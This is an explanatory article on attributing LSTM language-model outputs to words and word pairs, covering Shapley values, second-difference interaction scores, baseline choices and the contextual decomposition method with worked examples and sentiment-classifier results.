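# Measuring how word pairs interact in LSTM language models with Shapley-style attribution

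## Word interaction, LSTMs and Shapley values

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Attribution divides the model's output among its input words, giving each a number for its contribution. The interaction between two words is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers worked out how to measure interactions inside the long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a common design for language tasks. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, which splits the network's state into the share due to chosen words and the rest. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020) used this method to build a score for word pairs. Most of today's large language models are transformers, a different design, but the same definition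 of interaction applies to them.

Suppose a model that rates the sentiment of film reviews gives "bad" a score of −3, "not bad" +2, "good" +3 and "not good" −2 (the numbers are invented). Adding "not" raises the score of "bad" by 5 and lowers the score of "good" by 5. If the output were a sum of one fixed number per word, "not" would have to be worth both +5 and −5. Attribution methods avoid this problem by letting a word's number vary from sentence to sentence, but a high number for "not" in "not bad" doesn't show whether the model treats "not" as praise or as a word that reverses "bad".

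Real classifiers behave similarly. *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, a 2020 paper on attribution beyond single words, examined reviews rated by BERT, a transformer. In one review, most single words had a negative influence, but a strong positive interaction between "not" and "bad" led to a positive rating. In another, the single words had almost no influence, and the positive rating came from "couldn't" and "stop" together.

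### Inside an LSTM

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time. Each word enters as a vector $x_t$, its embedding. From step to step the network carries two further vectors: the cell state $c_t$, which is its running memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which it computes from that memory and uses for prediction. Both start at zero. Murdoch and colleagues write the update as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
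f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the intercepts $b$ are fixed once training ends. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets the fraction of each old memory entry that is kept. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate new content, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters the memory. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state.

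A linear layer then turns the hidden state into logits, $z_t = W h_t + b$, with one logit for each word in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

An LSTM language model computes logits for the next word from its hidden state $h_t$ after every word, so $h_t$ has to summarise everything up to position $t$. A sentiment classifier computes logits only once, after the last word, with one logit per class.

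Two words can affect each other at two kinds of place in these equations, one of which is the products. When "bad" arrives after "not", the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ carries some information about "not", and $x_t$ is the embedding of "bad". Both feed the input gate $i_t$ and the candidate $g_t$. If these were sums, $i_t = a + b$ and $g_t = c + d$, with $a$ and $c$ from "not" and $b$ and $d$ from "bad", their product would be $ac + ad + bc + bd$, where the terms $ad$ and $bc$ depend on both words. The forget gate has a similar effect, since "bad" helps set how much of the memory of "not" survives. Murdoch and colleagues built their method on this observation about gates.

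The other source of interaction between words is the LSTM's curved functions. If each of two words adds 1 to the sum inside a tanh, one word alone moves the result from 0 to 0.762, and both together move it to 0.964, well short of twice 0.762. The second word adds less because the curve has begun to flatten. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) describes the same effect in feedforward networks, where interactions arise at hidden units with nonlinear activation functions and then pass layer by layer to the output. If an LSTM's gates were constants and its tanh functions were straight lines, $h_t$ would be a weighted sum of the word vectors plus a constant, and no two words could interact.

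### Sharing credit between two words

Cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can gain by acting together, has a standard rule for dividing a joint result. A game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$ that gives a number for every subset of them. For attribution the players are words, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. Let the players join one at a time, and credit each with the change that its arrival makes. The Shapley value of a player is its average credit over all possible orders:

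$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in the early 1950s. His paper, *A value for n-person games* (online reprint, 2009), shows that three axioms determine it uniquely.

For "not bad", keep the invented scores from above and add two more: $v(\emptyset) = 0$ with neither word and $v(\text{not}) = -1$ for "not" alone. The rest are $v(\text{bad}) = -3$ and $v(\text{not, bad}) = 2$. Two words can join in two orders:

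| Order | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −1 | 2 − (−1) = 3 |
| "bad" first | 2 − (−3) = 5 | −3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 0 |

The shares add up to 2, which equals $v(\text{not, bad}) - v(\emptyset)$. This property, called efficiency, holds in every game. In any one order, each player's credit is the value after that player joins minus the value just before, so the intermediate values cancel when the credits are added. Averaging over orders doesn't change the total. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists four axioms that together uniquely determine the Shapley value: efficiency, symmetry (interchangeable players get equal shares), linearity (the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares) and the dummy axiom (a player that never changes anything gets zero).

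Efficiency is an attractive property, but it also hides the interaction. "Bad" got a share of 0, although adding it changes the output by 3 in either order, up in one and down in the other. In a second model, "not" alone scores 2, "bad" alone scores 0 and the two together score 2. Here "bad" has no effect, and "not" adds 2 whether or not "bad" is present. The Shapley values are again 2 and 0, and the total is again 2, so the shares alone can't distinguish the two models.

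The second difference does tell them apart. It is the output with both words, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither:

$$\Delta = v(\text{not, bad}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{bad}) + v(\emptyset)$$

In the first model this gives $2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6$, and in the second $2 - 2 - 0 + 0 = 0$. In the first model, "not" lowers the score by 1 when "bad" is absent and raises it by 5 when "bad" is present, a difference of 6. Comparing the effects of "bad" with and without "not" gives the same number, because the formula is symmetric. The sign depends on the output under study. A positive $\Delta$ means that the pair scores higher than the sum of its separate effects, so if the output is the logit of the negative class, the pair favors that class more than its separate effects would together.

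For two players, a word's Shapley value is its effect alone plus half of the interaction, so "not" gets $-1 + 3 = 2$ and "bad" gets $-3 + 3 = 0$. In larger games, the Shapley value splits each interaction within a group of inputs equally among the group's members, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. A word's Shapley value can therefore have a different sign from its own effect. In a movie-review example from *Explaining Explanations* (2020), "nonprofessional" had a negative effect of its own, but its context outweighed that effect and made its total attribution positive.

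A sentence usually has more than two words, and the others have to be held fixed. With a set $T$ of other words present, Dhamdhere and colleagues write the second difference of words $i$ and $j$ as

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

The second difference is zero when $j$ adds the same amount with and without $i$. Its value can change with $T$, and interaction indices average it over many choices of $T$. A related formula, which for a pair reduces to the second difference with the other input words masked, is used on current models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* with "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" jointly push the model towards the meaning "beginner". They also found that the scores can depend a good deal on the surrounding text. After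 a small change to the template around a multiple-choice question, the score for "lay" and "eggs" hardly moved (0.6242 to 0.6076), while the score for the four words "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.5175 to −0.0594.

Statisticians usually define interaction for a whole function. In *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026), two features have no interaction when the model's average output for values $a$ and $b$ has the form $c + \alpha(a) + \beta(b)$, so that the effect of one feature doesn't depend on the other. Every second difference of such a function is zero, so a single non-zero second difference proves that a function is not additive. A single zero doesn't prove that the function is additive, because the same two positions might interact strongly when they hold other words.

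The choice of output scale also affects the measured interaction. Suppose each of two words raises the logit of one class by 1, from 0 to 1 to 2, while the logit of the only other class stays at 0. The second difference of the logit is zero, but the probabilities are 0.500, 0.731 and 0.881, and their second difference is about −0.081. Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct answer, whereas Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, apply the softmax first so that scores from different sentences are comparable.

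### What it means for a word to be absent

Three of the four terms in the second difference require the model's output with at least one word absent. A network has no built-in way to mark a word as absent, so something has to replace it. This replacement is called the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention a zero embedding vector, an out-of-vocabulary word and the feature's average over the training data. Singhvi and colleagues use the padding token, a filler symbol that evens out the lengths of texts. When Murdoch and colleagues ran a competing method, Integrated Gradients, they chose sequences of periods after extended experimentation.

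None of these is neutral for an LSTM. If a zero vector replaces $x_t$, the forget gate becomes $\sigma(V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$, which is below 1, so the old memory still shrinks. The candidate can also add content computed from $h_{t-1}$ and the intercept. Deleting the word avoids this extra step but moves every later word one position earlier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the baseline for a model that learned to fill in masked words, so the token came to represent missing information. Autoregressive models, including LSTM language models, predict each word from the words before it and have no such trained baseline. They never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing words.

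An interaction score depends on the baseline, the input that stands in for an absent word. Suppose "very" replaces the absent "not" in the "not bad" example, and the model scores "very bad" at −4 and "very" without "bad" at 0.5. The second difference rises from 6 to $2 + 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 7.5$, though neither the network nor the sentence has changed. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, treat the baseline and the masking scheme as modelling decisions that define the game. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. A study that doesn't state its baseline therefore leaves its interaction scores only partly defined.

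### Co-occurrence and attention

Words that often appear together in text need not interact inside a model, because the second difference measures the function that the network computes, not co-occurrence in the data. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) illustrates this distinction with small examples. In one, the outcome is $Y = 4X_1 + 2X_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1. The second difference is $6 - 4 - 2 + 0 = 0$, yet because the features are correlated, they predict $Y$ better together than their separate predictive powers would suggest. In another, the function is $4(X_1 \oplus X_2) - 1$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one feature is 1. This function is pure interaction, with a second difference of $-1 - 3 - 3 - 1 = -8$.

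In language models too, words that often occur together don't always interact strongly. Singhvi and colleagues found that BERT's interactions were stronger than average between parts of a multiword expression such as an idiom, but weaker between the pieces of a single word, even though those pieces occur together about as reliably as anything in text. They suggest this is probably because each piece is predictable from its context. Saphra and Lopez make a similar point with the sentence "Socrates asked the student trick questions", where knowing that "trick" and "student" co-occur is not enough to compose a shared meaning for them.

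Correlation between inputs can still affect an interaction score, depending on how the method handles absent inputs. If it replaces an absent input with values that are likely given the remaining inputs, the dependence between them becomes part of $v$. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) gives an extreme example, $f = x_1 x_2$ with $x_1$ always equal to $x_2$. Knowing either input reveals the other, so each alone accounts for the full product. Subtracting both separate effects leaves $-x_1x_2$, an interaction with the wrong sign. A fixed baseline avoids this error but feeds the network unnatural sentences.

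Some authors use "interactions" to mean attention weights, which a transformer uses to compute the vector at each position partly as a weighted average over other positions. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026), for instance, displays "token interactions" as attention scores. For sequential models, which have no attention matrix, it instead uses the size of the gradient from an input position to an output position. Both quantities connect one input to one output, whereas the second difference measures how the presence of one input changes another input's effect on the output.

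Attention weights can still be useful for attribution. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trained a method on them that performed competitively with one that removes parts of each input and needs much more computation. According to the paper, however, the weights capture only first-order effects of such removals and miss effects from interactions between tokens. Murdoch and colleagues had already objected in 2018 that attention cannot describe interactions between words or indicate which class a word supports. For example, a model could put equal weight on "not" and "bad" whether it adds up their contributions or lets one reverse the other.

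## How contextual decomposition isolates a word's contribution

Contextual decomposition (CD) never takes a word out of the sentence. The LSTM reads its input as usual, and for each cell state and hidden state CD computes two vectors that add up to it. Murdoch and colleagues write them as

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The inside part, $\beta$, is the contribution that the word or phrase the user asks about makes on its own. The outside part, $\gamma$, is everything else, including any effect that the word or phrase has only in combination with other words. After the last word, the output layer converts the inside part into a score for each class, $W\beta_T$. Since $Wh_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T$, this score has the same units as the logits, and Murdoch and colleagues read it like a coefficient in a logistic regression.

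Splitting a state is easy where the network multiplies it by a matrix, because $V(\beta + \gamma) = V\beta + V\gamma$. Contextual decomposition (CD) splits the output of nonlinear activation functions with Shapley values. For products, it expands them and uses a rule to assign each term to $\beta$ or $\gamma$.

### Dividing a gate among its inputs

Once CD has split the previous hidden state, the sum inside a gate has four terms: $Wx_t$ from the current word, $V\beta_{t-1}$ from the inside part, $V\gamma_{t-1}$ from the outside part, and the intercept $b$. CD needs a number for each term, and the numbers have to add up to the gate's value. For a tanh with terms $y_1, \dots, y_N$ the requirement is

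$$\tanh\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\Bigr) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} L_{\tanh}(y_k)$$

The number $L_{\tanh}(y_k)$ is the gate share of term $k$. For vectors, the calculation runs separately for each entry.

An earlier method solved a similar problem for whole words. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, applied the cell update repeatedly, back to the first word, and obtained

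$$c_T = \sum_{k=1}^{T} e_k, \qquad e_k = f_{k+1} \odot \dots \odot f_T \odot i_k \odot g_k$$

Each $e_k$ is what the network wrote into memory at word $k$, multiplied by every later forget gate. The hidden state depends on the tanh of this sum. To split the tanh, Murdoch and Szlam added the words in reading order and credited word $k$ with

$$\tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_k) - \tanh(e_1 + \dots + e_{k-1})$$

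These differences form a telescoping sum, so the intermediate values cancel and only $\tanh(c_T)$ is left. Multiplying a word's difference by the output gate and the output weights gives its contribution to a logit. A simpler version, which took the change in $\tanh(c_t)$ at each word and ignored later forgetting, often marked unimportant words as important.

The 2017 scores had some practical value. Murdoch and Szlam collected phrases with consistently high scores and built a classifier that only searches a review for those phrases. On Yelp reviews it reached 86.5% accuracy, against 95.3% for the LSTM it imitated. But $e_k$ isn't due to word $k$ alone. Its input gate and candidate depend on the previous hidden state, and so on earlier words, while later words set the forget gates that multiply it. Isolating one word's contribution would require decomposing the gates as well.

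That is where the telescoping sum runs into trouble, because it needs an order. Words have one, but the terms inside a gate don't, since the network adds them in a single step. The choice of order makes a large difference. Take a tanh with the terms 2 and 1, whose value is $\tanh(3) = 0.9951$:

| Order | Share of the term 2 | Share of the term 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 first | 0.9640 | 0.0310 |
| 1 first | 0.2335 | 0.7616 |
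| Average | 0.5987 | 0.3963 |

In each order, the first term takes most of the credit, because the tanh curve flattens. Murdoch and colleagues therefore averaged over all orders. With two terms, the share of $y_1$ is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr]$$

Four terms have only 24 possible orders, so CD can go through them all. The result is a Shapley value in which the players are the terms of the sum and an absent term counts as zero. This zero is a baseline, but CD applies it inside the gates and leaves the text intact.

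Saphra and Lopez give the same formula for the sigmoid, but with $\sigma(y_1)$ as the last term, apparently a misprint for $\sigma(y_2)$. As printed, $\sigma(y_1)$ cancels and leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(y_1+y_2) - \sigma(0)]$, which would give $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal shares whatever their sizes.

A term's share depends on the other terms in the sum. A term of 1 gets 0.7616 if it is alone in the tanh, 0.4820 next to another 1, and 0.3963 next to a 2. If the 1 comes from a word in focus and the 2 from the rest of the sentence, the word would have a larger inside part if the rest of the sentence contributed less to the gate's input. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, regard this as a flaw because the inside part is supposed to be the phrase's own contribution, yet its formula includes the outside part.

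How the terms are grouped can also change the shares. In the equations of Murdoch and colleagues, the current word has its own gate share. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) restate the method with one change. They add the current word to the inside term if it is in focus, or to the outside term if it isn't, before computing the shares. For example, if a tanh has three terms of 1, each gets a third of 0.9951, so two of them together get 0.6634. If those two are first merged into a single term of 2, that term gets 0.5987, as in the table above.

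The sigmoid needs an extra step because $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, while $\tanh(0)$ is 0. Whatever order the terms are added in, the sigmoid's differences add up to its value minus 0.5. Suppose a forget gate receives 1 from the current word and 1 from its intercept, so its value is $\sigma(2) = 0.8808$. Averaging over both orders gives each term 0.1904, for a total of 0.3808. The missing 0.5 must be assigned to some term for the shares to add up to the gate's value.

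Murdoch and colleagues saw improvements when they used only the orders in which the intercept comes first. This also provides a natural home for the constant. The intercept gets $\sigma(1) = 0.7311$, the value that the gate would have without any other input, and the word gets the remaining 0.1497. Jin and colleagues write the rule out for an inside term $\beta$, an outside term $\gamma$ and an intercept $\zeta$:

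$$L_\sigma(\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(\beta + \gamma + \zeta) - \sigma(\gamma + \zeta)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\sigma(\beta + \zeta) - \sigma(\zeta)\bigr]$$

Every term here includes the intercept, whose share is $\sigma(\zeta)$, the remainder after subtracting the inside and outside shares. Jumelet and colleagues object that fixing the intercept's position inflates its share, and they use all orderings instead.

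### Sorting the products

Once every gate is written as a sum of shares, the products in the cell update expand into cross-terms. The forget gate has four shares and the old memory has two parts, so $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ yields eight cross-terms. The input gate and the candidate have four shares each, so $i_t \odot g_t$ yields sixteen. CD assigns each cross-term entirely to either the inside part or the outside part.

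A share counts as inside if it comes from the inside part of the previous hidden state, or from the current word when that word is in focus. It counts as outside if it comes from the outside part of the previous hidden state, or from a current word that isn't in focus. The intercept's share belongs to neither group. For the product of input gate and candidate, the rule of Murdoch and colleagues is then:

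| Input-gate share | Candidate share: inside | Candidate share: outside | Candidate share: intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside** | inside part | outside part | inside part |
| **Outside** | outside part | outside part | outside part |
| **Intercept** | inside part | outside part | outside part |

An intercept is a constant, so multiplying it by an inside part brings in no other word, and CD keeps the product in the inside part. The product of two intercepts is the same in every sentence, so it can't be the contribution of any particular phrase, and CD puts it in the outside part.

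When "bad" is the focus word in "not bad", the input gate and the candidate each split into a share from "bad" and a share from "not". The product of the two "bad" shares goes into the inside part. The product of the input gate's "not" share and the candidate's "bad" share goes into the outside part, because it measures how "not" changed the amount of "bad" that the network wrote into memory.

The forget gate follows the same logic. Old memory from the inside part stays inside if an inside share or the intercept's share multiplies it. If an outside share multiplies it, it moves to the outside part, because another word helped to preserve it. Old memory from the outside part always stays outside, even when a word in focus helped to preserve it.

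In formulas, let $L_{\text{in}}$ stand for the inside share of a gate or candidate and $L_b$ for its intercept's share, with a superscript to show which one it is. The update of the inside part is

$$\beta^c_t = \bigl(L^f_{\text{in}} + L^f_b\bigr) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + L^i_{\text{in}} \odot L^g_{\text{in}} + L^i_{\text{in}} \odot L^g_b + L^i_b \odot L^g_{\text{in}}$$

and the outside part is the rest, $\gamma^c_t = c_t - \beta^c_t$. Both parts start at zero. While the network reads the words before the phrase, the inside part remains zero, because there is nothing for the inside shares to come from. At the first word in focus it takes in content. After the phrase has ended, later words add nothing of their own to it, but it can still change: the forget gate's intercept shrinks it, and the inside part of the hidden state feeds back into the gates through the recurrent weights.

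The appendix to Murdoch and colleagues' paper combines the cases for words in and out of focus in one general formula, which appears to contain a misprint. In the outside part of the forget-gate product, the formula includes the current word's share only at time steps within the phrase, but according to the paper's text, it should be included only at time steps outside it. With the condition as printed, the two parts don't always add up to the cell state.

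The last step is the hidden state. CD splits $\tanh(c_t)$ between the two parts of the cell state with the two-term formula and multiplies both shares by the same output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t)$$

Murdoch and colleagues didn't divide the output gate as they did the forget gate, because they found that doing so didn't improve results. The output gate depends on every word read so far, so words outside the focus can still scale the inside part up or down. Jumelet and colleagues explain that in a network with several LSTM layers, each of the two parts also feeds into the matching part in the layer above.

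CD requires no retraining or change to the model, but it needs a separate pass through the network for each choice of words in focus, so scoring every word of a sentence of $T$ words takes $T$ passes. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, a 2019 comparison by Arras, Osman and colleagues, describes this as computationally demanding compared with methods that score all words in one forward and one backward pass. The recursion above is specific to LSTMs, but *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (2024) generalised the approach to transformers.

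### Two words in a one-unit LSTM

An LSTM with a single unit is enough to follow the whole calculation, because every vector becomes one number. Let all intercepts and all recurrent weights be zero. The input weight is 1 for the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate, and 0 for the output gate, which is therefore always $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The sentence consists of two words, A and then B, and each enters as the number 1. (The figures below come from unrounded values, so the last digit can differ from a calculation with the rounded ones.)

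At each word, the forget gate and the input gate are $\sigma(1) = 0.7311$ and the candidate is $\tanh(1) = 0.7616$. The network writes $0.7311 \times 0.7616 = 0.5568$ into memory each time:

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= 0.5568 \\
c_2 &= 0.7311 \times 0.5568 + 0.5568 = 0.9638 \\
h_2 &= 0.5 \times \tanh(0.9638) = 0.3730
\end{aligned}
$$

The gate shares are the same at both words. In each sigmoid, the intercept comes first and gets $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, even though it is zero. The word gets the remaining 0.2311. In the candidate, the word gets all of the 0.7616.

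**A in focus.** At the first step, everything that the network writes belongs to the inside part: $(0.2311 + 0.5) \times 0.7616 = 0.5568$. Then B arrives, which is outside the focus. The network keeps 0.7311 of its memory of A, but only 0.5 of this comes from the forget gate's intercept, and B accounts for the rest. CD therefore leaves $0.5 \times 0.5568 = 0.2784$ in the inside part and moves $0.2311 \times 0.5568 = 0.1286$ to the outside part. The new content from B, 0.5568, also goes outside, for a total of 0.6854. To get from the cell state to the hidden state, CD splits the tanh:

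$$L_{\tanh}(0.2784) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(0.2784) + \tanh(0.9638) - \tanh(0.6854)\bigr] = 0.2112$$

Half of this, 0.1056, is A's contribution to the hidden state.

**B in focus.** Now the content from A is in the outside part from the start. It stays there at the second step, when the network keeps 0.4070 of it, even though B has helped to hold the forget gate open. The inside part receives the 0.5568 that the network writes at B. Its share of the tanh is

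$$L_{\tanh}(0.5568) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(0.5568) + \tanh(0.9638) - \tanh(0.4070)\bigr] = 0.4328$$

and B's contribution to the hidden state is half of that, 0.2164.

| Word in focus | Cell: inside | Cell: outside | Hidden: inside | Hidden: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2784 | 0.6854 | 0.1056 | 0.2674 |
| B | 0.5568 | 0.4070 | 0.2164 | 0.1566 |

A and B have the same input value and the same weights, yet B's contribution is about twice as large because A's content had to pass through a forget gate and B's didn't. The gate kept 73% of A's content, but CD credits A only with the 50% that the intercept alone would have kept. The remaining 0.1286 exists because both words were present. CD counts it as outside the focus whether the focus is A or B, so it is not part of either word's contribution.

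For the same network, the 2017 telescoping sum starts from $e_A = 0.4070$ and $e_B = 0.5568$ and adds A first, so A gets $0.5 \times \tanh(0.4070) = 0.1930$ and B gets the remaining 0.1800. A gets more credit partly because it keeps the memory that B preserved, and partly because tanh is steepest near zero, where the first word is added. These two credits add up to the full 0.3730. The CD contributions add up to 0.3220, and CD later uses the shortfall to score a pair's interaction.

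The example also shows that an undivided output gate can let B change A's contribution to the hidden state. If B entered the output gate with weight 1 as well, the gate would be 0.7311 at the second step, and A's contribution would rise from 0.1056 to 0.1544, even though neither A nor its inside part in the cell state would have changed.

### Tests on sentiment classifiers

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD in 2018 on two LSTMs that they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. One used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains movie reviews of 2 to 52 words and also labels the sentiment of phrases within them. This model classified 87.2% of the reviews correctly. The other used Yelp reviews, which average 160 words. It was trained on 560,000 of them and had an error rate of 4.6%. To save computation, the researchers ran the Yelp attributions only on a random sample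 of texts of at most 40 words.

Contextual decomposition (CD) was compared with four other methods. Gradient times input multiplies each word vector by the gradient of the output probability. Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual sentence. Leave one out replaces a word's vector with zeros and records the change in log probability. Cell decomposition is the 2017 telescoping method.

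The word-level test used a logistic regression as its yardstick. Such a model gives each word one fixed coefficient, whatever the context. If an attribution method works, the authors argued, its scores for the LSTM should bear a meaningful relationship to these coefficients. They measured it with the Pearson correlation over the words of the validation set:

| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
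| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Contextual decomposition was the only method near the top on both datasets. It had the highest correlation on SST, slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients, and the second highest on Yelp, behind its predecessor.

CD's lead on SST in 2018 was evidently not a stable property of the method, since it disappeared in a 2019 rerun by Jin and colleagues. On their SST model, an LSTM of the same general type, CD reached 0.623, while replacing the word with padding reached 0.649 and a gradient-based method called GradSHAP reached 0.702. Even simply giving the LSTM the word alone and using its output as the score reached 0.680. On Yelp, CD reached 0.745, ahead of padding (0.694) and GradSHAP (0.739) but behind giving the LSTM the word alone (0.791).

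Arras and colleagues object to using the logistic regression coefficients as the standard, because a bag-of-words model ignores order and context, which an LSTM can use. The objection is a good one, since the LSTM was four percentage points more accurate than the logistic regression on SST and so must treat at least some reviews differently. A faithful attribution would have to differ from the coefficients on those reviews, and the test would count that difference as an error. A high correlation does suggest that a method gets the usual direction of common sentiment words right, but it can't be used to rank two methods that both do so.

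One test of contextual decomposition (CD) used only the LSTM being explained, which sorts SST sentences into five classes. The test deleted up to three words per sentence, starting with those that a method rated most important for the correct class, and measured the change in accuracy. On a scale where random deletion scores 0 and deletion guided by leave-one-out probabilities scores 100, CD scored 92 and gradient times input 66. Leave-one-out has a built-in advantage on this scale because it measures almost the same thing as the test. On misclassified sentences, the test instead deleted the words rated most opposed to the correct class, to see whether accuracy would recover, and CD scored only 36. CD was good at finding words that support a prediction but much weaker at finding words that work against it.

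The phrase-level tests are more relevant to CD's purpose. Murdoch and colleagues examined the phrase "used to be my favorite" in the Yelp data. The phrase is negative, but "favorite" alone is strongly positive, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or highly negative, while CD rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

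To check that this wasn't a lucky example, they searched for phrases of up to five words that have a strong sentiment and contain a shorter phrase with a strong sentiment in the opposite direction. They scored sentiment with a logistic regression on word sequences and counted a phrase as strong if its score was above 1.5 in absolute value. The score distributions for positive and negative subphrases were clearly separate with CD but nearly identical with the four other methods.

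A similar test on SST used longer passages. It drew on reviews containing a phrase that takes up between one third and two thirds of the review and has the opposite label. One such review begins with praise for an actress and ends with a complaint about her choice of roles. If a method works, positive passages should mostly get positive scores and negative passages negative ones. A one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measured the separation as the largest gap, in the expected direction, between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' scores. It is 0 if there is no such gap and 1 if every positive passage scores higher than every negative one.

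| Method | Separation of positive and negative passages |
|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 |
| Leave one out | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |

Integrated Gradients gave 87% of the positive passages a negative score, and cell decomposition scored negative passages higher than positive ones. Both methods' scores evidently reflected much of the whole review's sentiment, so a positive passage in a negative review looked negative. Contextual decomposition reduces this effect because it assigns the cross-terms between a passage and its surroundings to the surroundings' contribution.

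Whether that makes CD more accurate depends on what we want to measure. Leave one out measures a passage's effect in its context, and in "used to be my favorite", "favorite" may well help push the LSTM towards a negative prediction. CD measures what the passage would contribute by itself. The SST labels also describe phrases by themselves, so the test favours methods that do the same. Arras and colleagues object that phrase labels, like word coefficients, ignore the rest of the sentence.

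Running the network on a phrase alone also scores the phrase by itself, and it takes less computation than CD. Jin and colleagues found that, on their LSTM, these scores had a correlation of 0.559 with the human labels in SST, compared with 0.473 for CD. Their own variant of CD, which averages over sampled surrounding words to reduce the influence of the actual context, reached 0.566. Besides scoring phrases, CD splits the internal state, and the inside part is a vector. Murdoch and colleagues averaged this vector over many sentences for each word. The nearest neighbours of "entertaining" included "engaging" and "funny", and those of "bad" included "awful" and "dull".

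## Scoring the interaction of a word pair

CD counts the effects that two words have on each other as part of their joint contribution, but not as part of either word's own. Subtracting the separate contributions from the joint one therefore leaves the interaction. Murdoch and colleagues scored pairs of words or phrases A and B in this way in 2018:

$$r(A,B) = s(A \cup B) - s(A) - s(B)$$

Here $s$ is the CD score after the last word. A two-class sentiment model has one score per class, and the researchers took the difference between them. Unlike the second difference, the formula needs no term for the output with neither word, because the inside part of CD stays at zero if no word is in focus.

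If the invented numbers for "not bad" were CD scores, its interaction would be 6, the same as the second difference. The interaction for "not good" would be $-2 + 1 - 3 = -4$, which is negative because combining the words moves the model towards the negative class.

### Negation in movie reviews

Murdoch and colleagues used this score to test whether their SST model had learned to handle negation. The treebank splits each phrase into two parts and labels the sentiment of the phrase and both parts. The researchers searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words whose first part had a negation word among its first two words and whose second part was positive or negative. Their negation words were "not", "n't", "lacks", "nobody", "nor", "nothing", "neither", "never", "none", "nowhere" and "remotely". Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted non-neutral phrases whose second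 part contained a non-neutral phrase.

The researchers classed each negation as positive or negative by the label of the whole phrase, so "isn't a bad film" is a positive negation and "isn't very interesting" is a negative one. For comparison, they also computed the interactions in all phrases of fewer than five words.

CD clearly separated positive from negative negations, and both groups lay near the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. Based on CD's scores, then, the model doesn't simply add a fixed amount for "not". The paper shows this in a plot of the distributions but doesn't give a separation statistic like the 0.74 it reports for longer passages.

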